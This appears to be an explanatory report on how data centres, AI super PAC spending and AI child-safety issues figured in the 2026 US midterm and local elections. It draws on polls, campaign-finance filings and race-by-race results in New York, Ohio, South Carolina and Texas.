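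The companies' main concession concerns electricity. When a utility builds power plants and lines, it recovers the cost from its customers over many years. If it builds them for a data centre that opens late or uses less power than expected, households and other businesses may have to cover the difference. In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House, promising to pay for the power their data centres need. The Rainey Center, an American policy group, tested the idea on voters and found that the share it made more supportive of data centres was 22 points larger than the share it made less supportive. For a promise to upgrade the grid, the margin was 33 points.

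Voters in a poll hear such messages unchallenged, and pledges help only if they are enforced. Several states are trying to make the same principle law by requiring data centres to pay for their own supply. That would address complaints about bills but not about water or noise, and some people seem impossible to persuade. The Virginia institute asked those who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 per person, and 22% would accept nothing under $1 million.

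## AI and child safety in the 2026 American elections

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress and many state governors, and some also voted directly on data centres. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They also won the Senate, giving them control of both chambers for the first time since 2023 (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)). Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote on them. Child safety had helped AI bills advance further in Congress than any other argument had, but it hardly featured in the campaigns.

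### The money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) used federal filings to trace the money. Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It passed $20 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission.

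Public First's money is harder to trace because much of it comes through a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has announced $40 million in gifts to the non-profit. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's money on elections. This condition has limited effect, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

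| Group | What it wants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light national rules in place of state laws | $125 million received |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $24.3 million passed to its super PACs |
| Tomorrow Together | AI regulation, and Democrats in office | $6.5 million of advertisements announced in October |
| Fairshake | Favourable rules for cryptocurrency | $154.5 million spent |

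AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is a lot for one industry, but less than 1% of Koltai's figure of $11 billion for political advertising in the whole campaign.

Most of the money went to primaries. By late October, Sledge calculated, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Fear of voters is a plausible reason for holding back. Another is that a super PAC can gain political allies cheaply by giving modest help to candidates who are bound to win, as Fairshake had already shown. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races with a clear or likely favourite,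 but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Much of the money had gone to Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so these losses don't show that the spending put voters off.

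### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. One praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. Public First's super PACs also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas without mentioning AI. Donors who want a hearing from a future member of Congress need the member to know who helped, but their advertisements can use whatever message makes voters like the candidate.

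Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, did make AI its subject. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that the group planned to spend $4 million attacking four House Republicans for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws. The charge was true but incomplete, because the ban was only one provision of Trump's tax and spending bill. Polls by the group, which was about to run advertisements on the ban, suggested that voters in the four districts cared more about the ban than about disputes over data centres, a surprising result for such a technical subject. Tomorrow Together also spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, opposed candidates of either party who were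 backed by AI money (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

Child safety is hard to find in any of this. Meta came closest when it launched a super PAC for state elections in September 2025 and named parents' control over how children use apps and AI as one of its aims. That aim relates to child safety, but it leaves most of the work to parents.

Tony Coder, who runs the Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation, cited the suicides of at least four children when he testified for AI rules in his state. Campaigners against the industry could have used such cases, but the Democrat's best-known attack in Ohio's Senate race was about data centres.

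One likely reason is that candidates attack each other on issues where they differ. Members of both parties had voted for child-safety bills that covered chatbots, and Republican and Democratic parents gave pollsters nearly the same answers about them. Data centres were easier to use in an attack, because an opponent might have approved one, given it a tax break or appeared at its opening. Still, nobody seems to have published a count of the year's political advertisements by subject, and AI and child safety did come up in smaller races, such as Doug Fiefia's Republican primary in Utah.

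### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in June for a safe seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the largest AI developers. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total from the filings is a little lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI.

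Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. His loss is weak evidence that the AI industry can buy the defeat of a critic, because the side that wanted regulation outspent the side that didn't by nearly two to one. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who cared about it could vote for either man. And he had advantages unrelated to AI, including years as an aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat they were contesting.

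Bores thought the money had won AI more attention as a political issue (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Losing candidates often look for something positive in a defeat, but he may be right. Leading the Future presumably hoped to deter other state legislators from writing AI bills, but those legislators have now seen that the author of such a bill can attract $15 million in support.

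### Ohio and the leaked memo

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost his Senate seat in Ohio in 2024, ran in 2026 for the state's other seat, which JD Vance had left to become vice-president. His opponent, Husted, had held the seat since Vance left, and Democrats could attack his record on data centres as the state's lieutenant governor. In July, Brown released two advertisements aimed at voters who opposed data centres (Parks (2026), in *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*). He called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

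In August a memo leaked from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation. The committee's strategists had written it for the big AI companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash*, quotes their warning that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". The strategists called data centres "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle". They wrote that a campaign could not repair the "toxic brand" of a whole industry, so the companies would quickly have to do it themselves.

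ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) treated the memo as a sign of how worried Republicans were, and they surely were worried. But the strategists were also asking rich companies for help, which gave them a reason to make the danger sound large, and they were blaming someone else in advance for a possible defeat.

Both candidates in Ohio's U.S. Senate race had adjusted their positions on data centres by then, according to Donaldson's *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). They ended up fairly close together, each calling for more oversight and neither supporting a complete halt to construction (The Highland County Press' *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*). However, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Husted also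 proposed a bill on data centres, which Senate Democrats blocked. They saw it as an attempt to help his campaign, as the title of Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign* (2026) indicates.

Brown won by about five points. White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him, but she also gives a total of $58.6 million for Ohio and two House races together, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

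The data centre issue may have helped Brown, but he didn't necessarily need it. He had lost by less than four points in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio by 11, and by 2026 the country had turned against Trump's party. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges evidence against its headline: Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That comparison is also unfair if candidates in difficult states were the most likely to try the theme. Reason instead suggests that Democrats had little to contrast themselves with because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

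### South Carolina and Texas

Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1998. The nickname alone would not have produced that result, and the more obvious cause is the national swing that gave Democrats 258 House seats. Leading the Future's spending was not enough to protect Graham from that swing.

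In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. She had blamed him for how fast companies were building data centres and called for a moratorium. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). By election day, both candidates offered some form of pause, although voters had reason to doubt how long Abbott's would last.

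Texas Democrats, who hadn't won a statewide election since 1994, also won a Senate seat and the post of agriculture commissioner. A sweep like that probably had causes well beyond data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an explanation from Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso. He said rural Texans had noticed that the politicians closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

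Democrats who had campaigned against the construction boom also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. In November 2025, Georgia voters had already elected two Democrats to the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, after a campaign largely about power bills.

### Local votes on data centres

Alex Lundry built an online tracker of every local ballot measure on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 measures in 10 states, and supporters of restrictions won 46. News organisations mostly used a count of 41 measures, of which they won 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures under either count.

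| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bond required from large data centres that seek a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

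In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. The ballot did not include the words "data center", so some voters may have been voting on red tape in general.

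These results are better evidence of opinion in the places that voted than in the country as a whole. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already angry enough to collect signatures, and only about 260,000 people voted across all 47 measures. But the margins match the national polls. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community.

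Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the familiar reasons of electricity costs, land use and local control. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot just before the election, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23%, while 15% chose harm from AI. That 15% is roughly the share of people who treat a data centre as a stand-in for AI itself. Wilmington's vote wasn't close, but that share is enough to matter in a vote that is.

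### How many voters cared

Estimates of how many people voted with AI or data centres in mind run from 3% to 57%, depending on how the pollster asked.

| Question | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence you a lot or somewhat? | TrueDot, first half of sample | 57% |
| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor? | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| Did candidates' positions influence you at all, and if so how much? | TrueDot, second half of sample | 33% |
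| Were AI data centres a crucial factor? | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| Were data centres your most important issue? | TrueDot | 3% |

TrueDot randomly divided its survey sample into two similar halves. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had mattered. It first let the other half answer that the positions hadn't mattered at all, and the share reporting any influence was 24 points lower in that half. OpenAI paid for the survey and would have liked the lower number, but the random split keeps that interest from biasing the comparison. The gap suggests that many of the 56% in NBC's exit poll answered as they did to be agreeable.

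NBC's question was also a flawed measure of concern about AI because it combined "AI and data centers" in one item. A parent worried about what a chatbot might say to a child would have given the same answer as a farmer worried about a data center's effect on his well.

The ranking of issues is more reliable than the percentages. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) were also well ahead of AI and data centres. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). Three-quarters of voters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond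 gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026).

Lundry and Reason both argue that data centres were part of the debate about living costs. Lundry points out that voters can't hold a referendum on grocery prices, but they can vote against a building they expect to raise their electricity bills. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to do so. Concern about living costs is probably the best explanation for the local votes, but it fits the races for Congress less well because members of Congress have little say over where data centres go.

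CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre chose Democrats. That would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue, since 87% of Democrats were opposed, compared with 62% of Republicans. Most Republicans who were opposed still voted for their own party. Many more voters therefore opposed data centres than were willing to switch parties over them.

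TrueDot also found that 28% of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had. This result recalls the complaints about the Stratos project in Utah.

### What the winners have promised

Most of the winners don't take office until January, and the plans they have described so far are mainly about data centres. Hinojosa wants her moratorium in Texas to last until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which it could do in the session that ends in mid-2027. The moratorium's effect depends largely on how she treats projects already under construction, which include the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and a 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

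Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centres "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Neither statement was about children, and Senator Hickenlooper's letter on AI two weeks later did not mention child safety. Public First Action has launched a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

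Some of the promises will be hard to keep. James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, campaigned to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost nearly $3.3 billion. That decision belongs to the state legislature, where he will have no vote as a U.S. senator.
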